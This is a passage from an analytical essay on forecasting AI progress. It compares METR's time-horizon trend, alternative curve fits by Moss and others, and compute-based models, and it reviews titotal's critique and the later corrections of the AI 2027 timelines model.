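The second step is to plot the logarithm of each AI's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, which implies a constant doubling time. The revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. The horizons used in the fit range from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

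METR extended the line to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. New employees often start to be worth their wages after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as a new hire does. The first version of the paper gave a central date of late 2029 and an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. The revision moved the central date to mid-2029.

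Kwa and colleagues got the interval by repeating the calculation 10,000 times. They resampled the tasks, the attempts and the AIs, multiplied the human times by random errors, and tried ten combinations of weighting and fitting settings. The interval was only about two years wide, and most of that spread came from the sampling of tasks and attempts. But they fitted a straight line every time. They wrote that most of their uncertainty came from outside the calculation, from future changes in the trend and the difference between their tasks and real work.

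They also showed that the forecast date depends more on the trend's slope than on its level. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month, and eight doublings take 4.8 years at 218 days each. A true horizon half as long would delay the date by one doubling, or 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

METR also tried fitting a straight line to the raw horizons and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Both fitted badly, while the exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. Thomas Kwa and colleagues thought that curves with more parameters would overfit, since they had data on only a dozen frontier AIs. They also left out a superexponential forecast. In the comments on METR's summary of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa explained that such a forecast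 would rest heavily on priors, because nobody could say whether each doubling should be 10% or 20% faster than the last.

The same summary warns of "substantial model error." For example, fitting the line only to data from 2024 and 2025 brings the one-month date forward by about two and a half years, which is more than the width of the 80% interval.

### The pace since 2025

The faster trend has held up better. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, compared with the 2.4-fold growth that a seven-month doubling time would have given. By March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and the warning about horizons above 16 hours.

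METR then added longer tasks and published the new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

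A month of work is about two doublings from 40 hours. At the current pace, AI would reach that length around the middle of 2027, more than a year before METR's first 80% interval begins. The larger task set makes the comparison rough, but the gap arises because the pace has changed, and resampling the data from 2019 to 2025 hardly alters the average pace over those years.

The new measurements also bear on whether the time horizon is the right quantity to extrapolate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR included work that depends on judgement. METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automated AI research needs judgement as well as the ability to do tasks that a program can score, but the trend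 line describes only the program-scored tasks.

### Moss's four curves

Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, replaced METR's two steps with a single model. He took it from item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. In its standard form,

P(success) = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the AI's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a measures how well the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. METR's fit treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Moss let difficulty rise with the logarithm of human time on average but vary from task to task around that average.

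He then tried four curves for how ability changes with release date:

- The linear curve adds the same amount of ability each year. Because difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, this is METR's exponential. It gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1.
- The quadratic curve lets ability accelerate, which makes the horizon grow superexponentially.
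- The power-law curve can bend either way. Fitted to the data, it bends upwards.
- The saturating curve is S-shaped and has a ceiling.

Moss compared the curves using a score that estimates how well each would predict results left out of the fit. The four scores were within about six points of each other, and the predicted success rates matched the observed ones almost equally well, so he treated the curves as tied. However, their mean crossing dates (with 95% credible intervals in brackets) differ widely.

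| Curve | One month, 50% success | 125 years, 50% success | 125 years, 80% success on a random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) | Aug 2034 (Apr 2033 to Feb 2036) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) | Sep 2031 (Sep 2029 to Mar 2035) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) | Dec 2030 (Feb 2029 to Dec 2033) |
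| Saturating | almost never | almost never | no date given |

The linear and quadratic mean dates are 10 months apart for a one-month time horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. For 125 years, the linear interval starts in June 2031, after the mean dates of both accelerating curves, and the quadratic interval ends before the linear mean. Moss thinks the choice between the curves depends on the forecaster's priors. If so, anyone who wants a single distribution has to weight the curves by judgement.

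Moss's dates for a one-month horizon look late for a doubling time of 4.3 months. The best AIs at the end of 2025 had horizons of four or five hours, and at that pace they would reach 167 hours, a working month, before the end of 2027 rather than in September 2028. His dates fit if he counts a month as all 730 calendar hours. In that case, his 125 years are calendar years too, and the linear curve would reach 125 working years about nine months sooner, though the gaps between the curves would remain.

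### Why the ceiling and the singularity have no dates

The saturating curve levels off below a one-month time horizon in nearly every version consistent with the data. Those versions have no crossing date, so Moss could not give a mean. Leaving the row out of a table of dates is easy to justify, but it removes the only curve that would have put probability on the threshold never being reached.

The estimated height of that ceiling is not very reliable. METR points out that the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so when the data cover only that side, small differences between measurements produce very different ceilings. METR says it did not fit an S-curve for this reason, but Moss's result shows that an S-curve predicts the existing data about as well as the other curves do.

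He also tried a curve in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date. After he fitted it to the data, the posterior distribution for that date was practically the same as the prior he started with. This happens when every candidate date fits the data about equally well once the other parameters adjust, so a singularity date reported from such a model reflects the modeller's prior assumption.

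Kwa replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 and that most of Moss's curves would not fit the earlier trend. He guessed that the linear curve and a power law that bends only slightly upwards would fit the whole period best. The objection is fair, because a curve that fits 18 months of data but not the previous five years is flawed.

Moss refitted all the curves to the combined data. Their scores were even closer, within about three points, so the longer record did not show that the linear curve was best. It did show progress speeding up around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and no single smooth curve fits that change well. Two straight lines that meet where the pace changes are the obvious candidate, but Moss mentioned this model without fitting it. It would forecast much the same dates as his linear curve, provided that the trend does not bend again. The history Kwa appeals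 to therefore supports exponential growth within each period, but an exponential fitted in 2023 would have missed the 2024 speed-up.

### A fit that put the turning point in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, another S-curve with a ceiling, directly to the horizons of 15 frontier AIs. They estimated that growth stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

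That comparison favours the sigmoid for reasons unrelated to how well it predicts future horizons. Squared error in raw time depends almost entirely on the few longest horizons, and GPT-2's two seconds barely affect it. METR minimised error in the logarithms, which weights every AI similarly. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, which helps it because Ge and colleagues tested both curves on the data used to fit them. They acknowledged all this and called the comparison unfair.

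New measurements soon exceeded the ceiling implied by the sigmoid fit. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point, and the best horizons in mid-2025 were around two hours, so the ceiling should be about four hours. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 AIs, was already above that, and so was its figure for Opus 4.6 about two weeks after the paper's date.

Ge and colleagues' second model, which has a better argument behind it, multiplies two sigmoids, one for a language model's basic ability and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches it to work through a problem before answering. They proved that a product of several staggered sigmoids grows roughly exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and flattens once the last component has matured. On this account, the trend stayed steady because a new technology arrived as gains from the old one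 ran out.

Their fitted model followed METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's November data show no plateau. But a new breakthrough would postpone the plateau in their model, so continued growth is much stronger evidence against the fitted dates than against the idea behind the model.

### Growth that depends on compute

All these curves use the calendar date as their only input. The date can stand in for the causes of AI progress only while those causes keep growing steadily. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what happens to the trend if spending on compute slows.

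Their model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon a function of effective compute. The second makes algorithmic progress depend on the compute available for experiments, with ideas getting harder to find. After a short adjustment period, they combine into

horizon growth = ε × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth

where ε is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute, and λ/β is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more experimental compute. (This β is unrelated to the one in METR's success curve.) Both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute had grown at steady rates up to 2025, which implies that ε is constant. Halve the growth of compute, and the growth of the horizon halves as well.

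As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where only compute changes. On logarithmic scales, the relationship between compute and time horizon was close to a straight line with the same slope for both families. This line explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. Two families are limited evidence, and the line flattened slightly at the top.

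They then use OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. The projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, it is seven years later than the simple trend predicts. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the slow period. Either delay is larger than the gap between any two of Moss's dated curves. Neither could be found by analyzing release dates, because compute and time rose together throughout the record.

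The model makes the strong assumption that compute is the bottleneck in research, so more AI researchers alone can never speed up progress. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which includes feedback from automation, assumes the opposite. Adding human researchers to the equation changes little, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, but adding AI researchers whose numbers grow with the horizon would change the results a lot.

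The recent acceleration is also hard to reconcile with strict proportionality. If the horizon now doubles in about four months instead of seven, either compute growth has risen in the same proportion or the constant of proportionality has changed. To allow for the flattening, Whitfill and colleagues fitted a variant with diminishing returns to compute, which delays a one-week horizon by seven years. According to press accounts of METR's November update, AI has already reached a one-week horizon.

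### Whether human hours keep measuring difficulty

METR's trend line also relies on another structural assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log t in the success curve with a flexible function f(log t), which converts human time into difficulty, and estimated its shape from the data.

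The fitted function is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. The flexible version predicted held-out results better than a straight-line version on all 12 scores, mostly because of the AIs whose horizons fall in the flat region.

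The flat region distorts the trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability without converting it to hours, rescaled the result, and found it almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's line therefore seems to track ability well, though the hours on its axis may be wrong.

The label matters a good deal for forecasts because the milestones are in human hours. An AI's horizon is the task length at which difficulty equals ability. If ability rises steadily, the horizon's doubling time is proportional to the slope of f at that length. If the slope above 40 hours were half the slope below, the horizon would double twice as fast with no change in the pace of AI progress, and if it were twice as steep, the horizon would double half as fast. A forecaster who extrapolates from 40 hours to 125 years of work assumes a constant slope across more than twelve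 doublings, a range with hardly any tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the relationship to hold for longer tasks, and they note that the usual checks on a straight-line model would not detect a change. All of Moss's dates, including those from the accelerating curves, assume that the relationship holds, so the spread of those dates does not include the uncertainty about that assumption.

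### How much today's horizon matters

Alexander Barry of METR examined the measurements themselves in March 2026, after fixing an error that had inflated some recent 50% horizons by up to about a quarter. To see how much the results depended on the other choices in the method, he tried about ten alternative success curves, dropped the tasks whose content was public, and simulated errors in the human task times.

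Barry concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which was so close to the upper limit of the task set that few hard tasks were left to constrain its fitted curve. When he changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon surprisingly fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks had made the curve too shallow, which raised its predicted success rate on long tasks.

Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon but stayed inside METR's published intervals, which Barry described as very wide. He thought task selection mattered more than any choice in the analysis. We can convert his figures into delays using Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months and assuming it stays constant.

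| Source of doubt about Opus 4.6 | Effect on its 50% horizon | Shift in forecast dates |
|---|---|---|
| Other success curves | up to 35% lower | up to 3 months |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower | 3 months |
| Errors in human times | 0 to 60% lower | 0 to 6 months |
| Which tasks METR happened to include | often a factor of 2 either way | 4 months either way |

These shifts are small compared with the 31 months between Moss's linear and quadratic dates. The two findings are compatible because Barry varied the estimate of AI's current capabilities, while Moss varied the assumption about how they will grow. Barry's finding therefore doesn't show that the forecast is robust to the choice of curve.

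Their dispute over the 80% horizon shows how large the first kind of uncertainty can be. METR estimated 42 minutes for a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5. Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only about 5 for a task picked at random, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate. Moss accused METR of reporting the optimistic version. Kwa and Barry replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task version, and Moss withdrew that part of the criticism. Barry suspected that Moss's figure was too low because Moss had treated rough guesses at human times as if they were timed attempts. Even a twentyfold difference in the horizon moves Moss's dates for a 125-year horizon by only 10 to 20 months.

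The two kinds of uncertainty overlap when an error grows with task length. Such an error changes the slope of the trend line, whereas an error that affects every AI equally moves the whole line up or down. Barry's simulation suggests that correcting for noise in the human times would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third and barely change those of AIs before Opus 4.5. That would make the most recent part of the trend less steep and weaken the case for acceleration.

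The slope has changed little in such tests so far. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis from late November, allowed for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. These adjustments changed individual horizons by up to a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time by at most 10%. Over the 15.6 doublings from 5 hours to 125 working years, a 10% change in doubling time shifts the arrival date by about seven months.

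ErnestScribbler could not use the public data to test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong. Barry is also concerned that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had timed human attempts in early 2026. Long tasks are also the ones that could distinguish between Moss's curves, so choosing between the curves depends on the human times that METR knows least well.

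## The AI 2027 timelines model and titotal's critique

METR's data did not establish which growth curve was right when Lifland and Jurkovic published their forecast in April 2025, so they assigned weights to three curves and sampled among them in a simulation. The forecast accompanied AI 2027, a scenario in which AI surpasses people at every mental task by the end of 2027. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks.

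Two months later titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, worked through the model's code and published a critique almost as long as the model's own write-up. Eli Lifland and his colleagues corrected some of the faults and measured how many months the corrections moved the forecast date. Critics of timeline models can seldom quantify the effect of a fault in this way.

### How the model produced its dates

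The AI 2027 timelines model forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. Under the full definition of this milestone, a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 AI coders for every human engineer, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Lifland and Jurkovic built two versions of the model. The simpler one starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and projects when it will reach the length the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder needs. It then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better AIs in-house than they have released.

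Most inputs follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The forecaster gives an 80% interval, and the median is the geometric mean of its two ends. For the cost and speed adjustment, the interval runs from half a month to 30 months, so the median is about four months. Lognormal inputs have long upper tails, which is one reason Lifland's interval for the superhuman coder extended to 2039 when his median was August 2027.

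Each run also samples a growth curve. In 45% of Lifland's runs and 40% of Jurkovic's, the curve is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Most of the other runs have constant doubling times.

Whatever the curve, the model then speeds it up to allow for AI's help with research. It measures the distance to the milestone in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and works through them faster as AI improves. The code used

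m(x) = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)ˣ

where x is the share of the distance already covered and m is the factor by which AI multiplies algorithmic progress. It starts at m₀, about 1.1, and ends at m₁, the value for a superhuman coder, which Jurkovic put at 5.5 and Lifland at 8.5. Algorithms account for half of progress and computing power, which AI does not speed up, for the other half. The overall pace is therefore (m + 1)/2, and with Lifland's figures it ends at 4.75 times the 2024 pace.

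As a result, even the "exponential" runs accelerate in calendar time. Their growth is exponential only when measured in 2024 months, which the team clarified in a note after titotal complained.

### A curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date

The write-up described the superexponential curve in words and gave no equation, so titotal derived one. It starts from the total time for n shrinking doublings, familiar from the first worked example:

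t = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

Solving for n and multiplying the starting horizon H₀ by 2ⁿ gives the horizon at time t:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − 0.1t/T₀)^(−6.58)

The exponent is ln 2 / ln 0.9. When t reaches T₀/0.1, the bracketed term is zero and the horizon is infinite. With Lifland and Jurkovic's central doubling time of 4.5 months, this happens 45 months after the start, around the end of 2028, without counting any speed-up from AI research. That date doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the threshold for a superhuman coder. For 2030, the formula gives a complex number.

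A Reddit user, mambo-12345, cut the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because the runs with constant doubling times needed 36 more doublings. At 4.5 months each, those doublings add more than 13 years. On the superexponential curve, with Lifland's central threshold of ten years of work, they add only eight months.

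Lifland's team replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. They argued that the difficulty of a doubling depends on what the AI can already do, so a far shorter horizon would also double much more slowly. Under their rule, the first doubling in the nanosecond case would take about 16 years and the horizon would become infinite after 163 years, which is no longer absurd. But the original code treated the starting horizon and the doubling time as unrelated inputs, and anyone who changed only the horizon, as the Reddit user did, got a meaningless forecast with no warning.

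The original code also treated the 15 minutes and the 10% as fixed values. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled the reasoning behind the 10% as "We'll just set it to 0.9, seems roughly reasonable".

Of these two omissions, the rate at which doubling times shrink matters much more than the starting horizon. Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling, which delays the milestone by less than a month on the superexponential curve and by 4.5 months on the constant one. With Lifland's central threshold and no help from AI research, the horizon reaches the threshold in 51 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, 37 months if it is 10% shorter, and 22 months if it is 20% shorter.

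Lifland's median shifted by only a month when he made the rate uncertain. This is consistent with titotal's claim that the rate is one of the model's most influential inputs, because spreading an input around its old central value mostly widens the forecast rather than moving its median.

### Running the model backwards

A backcast runs a model backwards to check it against what has already happened. In titotal's backcast, AI progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI's help with research. Nikola Jurkovic's own estimate of that speedup was 3% to 30%. The backcast also put the 2022 multiplier, which is the speed of research with AI relative to research without it, at around 0.6. This makes no sense, because it would mean that AI slowed research down.

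The cause was a coding error. Lifland had meant to apply the exponential growth only to the part of the multiplier above 1:

m(x) = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))ˣ

This gives a multiplier of 1.87 halfway to the milestone with his figures, whereas the published code gave 3.06. The table shows how the error changes the time needed to reach a superhuman coder with Lifland's central inputs, including the four months for cost and speed.

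| Curve | No help from AI research | Help as coded | Help as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 41 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| Constant doublings | 77 months | 40 months | 50 months |

The error removes five months from one curve and ten from the other. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that it changes the simulated median by about nine months.

The table also shows that, with or without the correction, AI research cuts the time by about the same proportion on both curves (nearly half as coded and about a third as intended). This is because the multiplier depends on the share of the distance covered, not on what the AI can do at that point. The proportion would be the same if the milestone were ten times as far away. The write-up offered little argument for this structural assumption.

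With the error fixed, the team compared the backcast with six people's estimates of how much earlier AIs had sped up research, and found the match reasonable. Three of the estimates came from Lifland, Jurkovic and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, and the other three came from junior researchers working with them. The comparison therefore shows that the backcast is now consistent with its makers' beliefs about the past, but it is weak evidence that those beliefs are right.

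The backcast of the time horizon is a better check because METR measured the horizons. After the fix, the superexponential curve matched them much better and the constant curve matched them worse. The team attributed the improvement to luck because they had not run a backcast before publishing.

The speed-up had another problem, even if the code had matched Lifland's intentions. He told AXRP that the model wrongly treated an AI that doubles the speed of research as doubling the pace of progress from then on. The multiplier compares researchers with and without the AI at one moment. As research continues, the easy improvements run out and the same AI achieves less. An AI that made today's research a million times faster would still achieve little if algorithms were already close to their limit.

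### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other version of the model, called benchmarks-and-gaps. It first estimates when an AI will score about as well as the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. It then adds the time needed to close the gaps between those tidy tasks and the real work of an AI company.

Lifland's median estimates, in months at the 2024 pace, were 18 for handling longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 1.4 for juggling several projects, 1.7 for specialised skills, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had missed. These add up to about 42 months, compared with 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

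The same equations gave a median of 2027 with Jurkovic's estimates, 2028 with Lifland's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, the FutureSearch forecasters also made an unpublished forecast that allowed for factors outside the model, with a median of November 2033. The five-year spread in the model's medians is parameter uncertainty and shows how much the result depended on whose estimates were used.

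The write-up fitted an S-curve to past RE-Bench scores, and the curve projected that AI would reach the best-human score some time in 2026. But titotal found that the simulation never used this fit. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said the fit had informed his range, which he widened because he thought the fit left out too much uncertainty. This is a legitimate use of judgement, but a reader could easily have thought the date came from the data.

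The S-curve depended on an assumed ceiling of about 2.0, well above the best-human score of 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that AI had almost reached it and would never get to 1.5. Lifland's team rejected that fit because METR's reference solutions already scored above that ceiling. They were right, but the example shows that the scores alone gave little indication of when progress would level off. The team later agreed that the RE-Bench step had served little purpose and dropped it.

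They also conceded that the runs meant to have constant doubling times contained some acceleration. The model assumed that the horizon would be doubling about every three months by the time AI matched the best humans on RE-Bench. They had lowered this figure partly to allow for superexponential growth, but they used it in every run. This also made the two curves look more alike than they should have.

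*Comments on AI 2027* raises a different objection, that people who list the gaps between a benchmark and real ability tend to find more once AI has closed the listed ones. One of the scenario's authors replied that with earlier benchmarks it had generally been clearer in advance that solving them would fall far short of real ability, but accepted chess as a warning, since people once thought it required general intelligence. To address this problem, Lifland allowed 5.5 months for gaps he had missed. The 80% interval for that allowance ended at 30 months, which is generous if his list is nearly complete but much too short if chess is the right guide.

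### Equally good fits and six different futures

titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the METR data, each with three free parameters, to show how little the data constrained the forecast. One is the superexponential curve without any speedup from AI research. In the other, the number of completed doublings is a quadratic function of time, so doublings get faster without ever becoming instantaneous. The two curves fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the superexponential curve gives an infinite time horizon and the quadratic one gives a horizon of a few months.

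The best fit for the first curve has a first doubling of 4.6 months, with each later doubling 8.4% shorter. These values are close to the 4.5 months and 10% that Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen by hand. Their curve therefore described the past quite well on its own, and the mismatch came from the faulty speed-up applied on top of it.

The critique ended with six curves, each with a story about why some of the data should count more. The table gives the dates when each curve, starting from mid-2025, reaches Jurkovic's threshold of six working weeks and Lifland's threshold of ten years.

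| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant doublings at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadratic | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

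The dates range from less than a year away to never, and titotal endorsed none of them. Both mid-2026 dates have passed. According to an interview that AXRP published in August 2026, METR's latest time horizon was about 14 hours at 50% success, far below six working weeks at 80%. The two fastest curves therefore look too fast, including one that used the AI 2027 model's own central inputs.

Lifland's team, which had itself published a mixture of curves, did not dispute this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited their own blog. Every date in the table except "never" falls within Lifland's original 80% interval of October 2025 to 2039.

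That counts against the critique's conclusion that the published distributions are "severe underestimates" of the uncertainty, at least as a claim about their width. The team partly accepted the charge, saying they also had uncertainty from outside the model. The critique has a better case against an assumption behind all six curves, that METR's time horizon measures what makes a good AI researcher. If it does not, an AI could pass either threshold without being a superhuman coder. Lifland partly allowed for this in his threshold. He thought an AI that could do six months of real work would be enough, but raised the figure to ten years on METR's kind of task, partly because those tasks leave out difficulties such as poor feedback. Every run still assumed that some horizon would be long enough.

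### Which corrections moved the date

Two of titotal's points concern plain errors in code. One is the faulty multiplier, and the other is a graph on the AI 2027 website showing a curve in which each doubling was supposed to be 15% easier than the last. The model used 10%, and no run of it had produced that curve. The graph had no effect on the forecast, but Lifland's colleagues had compared newly released AIs with it and taken the match as mild support for their forecast. The team apologised, and later found that the graph's code did not implement the 15% correctly either. They added that the curve rose faster in 2025 than a typical run of the model did, so comparing new AIs with it had made the model look less successful than it was.

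Titotal's structural criticisms concern the shape of the superexponential curve, the equation for AI's help with research, and the reliance on time horizons. Other criticisms concern parameter choices, such as the fixed values of 15 minutes and 10%, or a doubling time that relied on one recent year of fast progress.

This sorting makes the line between an error and a structural fault look clearer than it is. titotal concluded from the poor backcast that the speed-up equation was unjustified, while Lifland explained that the code contained a different equation from the one he had intended. On either account, the simulation used the wrong equation, and readers could not have detected this from the published interval.

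Peter Johnson, another critic, had prompted a revision in May 2025, before titotal's post appeared. The table combines that revision's changes with the later correction of the multiplier. Its figures are for the simpler version of the model with Lifland's inputs.

| Correction | Kind | Effect on the median |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for diminishing returns to research | Structure | 13 months later |
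| Make superexponential growth likelier at longer horizons | Structure | 5 months later |
| Fix the research multiplier | Coding error | 9 months later |
| Make software's share of AI progress uncertain | Parameter | 3 months later |
| Make the 10% rate uncertain | Parameter | 1 month later |
| Raise software's share from 50% to 55% | Parameter | 1 month earlier |

Altogether, the corrections moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Two structural changes account for about 18 of the 27 months, and the parameter changes for about three. The separate effects don't add up exactly because of sampling noise. In the compute-based models, by contrast, new input values caused most of the shift.

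The comparison may understate the structural share, because none of these corrections replaced the formula for the superexponential curve. The team tried other functions for its next model but found none that suited Lifland's intuitions better and was about as simple. The comparison also depends on which critics wrote in. Still, a correction of a little over two years is small compared with an interval of almost 14 years, and the new median was well within the old range. The forecast's main failing was that it put more than half its probability before 2028.

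The May revision alone moved the upper end of the interval by 13 years, from 2039 to 2052, while the same changes to the equations delayed the median by only a year and a half.

### The case for superexponential growth

The team's view of the curve's shape moved further from titotal's. In December 2025 they wrote that a 45% weight on superexponential growth had been too low, and Lifland later told AXRP that he had raised it to 90% for the replacement model.

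The AI 2027 team's main argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI much better than people at coding would have an infinite time horizon. By this they meant that it would succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length that people can complete. Titotal took an infinite horizon to mean a task that takes a person forever, which is absurd. If AI reaches an infinite horizon, in the team's sense, with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

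Lifland and Jurkovic had mentioned this argument in a footnote in April but declined to rely on it. METR scores an AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it does better than a person, so an AI whose success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer has a finite horizon no matter how far it outperforms people. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, raised the related problem that METR bases a task's length only on the times of people who completed it. If one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task in an hour, an AI that succeeds at 30% of such tasks has a 50% horizon below one hour, although it far outperforms people.

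The team also argues that later doublings should be easier because they require different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and error correction, which help with every part of every long task. Responding to an earlier version of this argument, titotal pointed out that AI learns from examples, and that there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. An amateur can do a week's work by copying code, but a year's work may need someone with years of experience.

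Both arguments make acceleration at very long horizons plausible, but neither supports a rate of 10% or a start at 15 minutes. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard different doublings were before working out what those estimates implied for the curve. He concluded that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones, and that strong acceleration would probably begin at horizons of weeks to months. The May revision moved in this direction by giving only a 25% chance that acceleration starts immediately.

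The far end of the curve is also hard to explain. With the central inputs, the horizon would grow from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, even without help from AI research. A company's chips, data and staff barely change in five weeks, so nearly all the gain would have to come from skills the AI already had.

At least one check on the theory is possible before then. Lifland told AXRP that if AI is getting better at long-horizon work in general, its success rate should fall less and less steeply as tasks get longer, but that this did not seem to be happening yet. The team regards the recent data as weak evidence in either direction, so the 90% comes almost entirely from the conceptual arguments.

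### Acting on a model known to be flawed

The sharpest disagreement was about whether anyone should use such a model. As a physicist, titotal expects a model to have a strong conceptual basis or a record of matching data before people use it to make decisions, and found that this one had neither. Some readers had already changed their life plans because of AI 2027. titotal advised them to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and avoid any that would go badly if the forecast was wrong.

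Lifland's team replied that combining a flawed model with intuition is better than relying on intuition alone. They compared AI 2027 to US military war games that simulate an invasion of Taiwan, which are useful even though no one expects a real war to unfold the same way. They also argued that people can't avoid acting on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to spend three years at law school assumes something about AI even if they don't put a number on it, and ignoring the subject amounts to assuming that advanced AI will arrive late.

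The advice to make robust plans is also harder to follow than it looks. A plan can be robust only over some range of dates, and "extreme uncertainty" might mean anything from a few decades to a thousand years. For some choices, no plan works well across the whole range. Someone who wants to influence AI policy should take a government job at once if the important decisions are two years away, but should probably build expertise first if they are 30 years away.

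A model can be worse than none. Paul Samuelson's economics textbook projected for decades that Soviet output would overtake America's, and readers would have been better informed without the projection. A model can also distort the intuition that is supposed to correct it. Lifland told AXRP that working on the time-horizon forecast had shortened his timelines, and Kokotajlo changed his median partly because of the same model. Both changes came while the code still contained the faulty multiplier.

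Lifland's own record gives some support to each side. In April 2025 his simulation had a median of August 2027, but he set his overall forecast at 2030 because he expected the factors he had left out to cause delays on balance. After he corrected the simulation, its median was November 2029, which was closer to his overall forecast than to the original median. This favours the team's view that modellers should adjust results by hand. It also means that the calculation made the forecast worse in this case, and a reader who trusted the simulation over Lifland's judgement would have been misled by more than two years.

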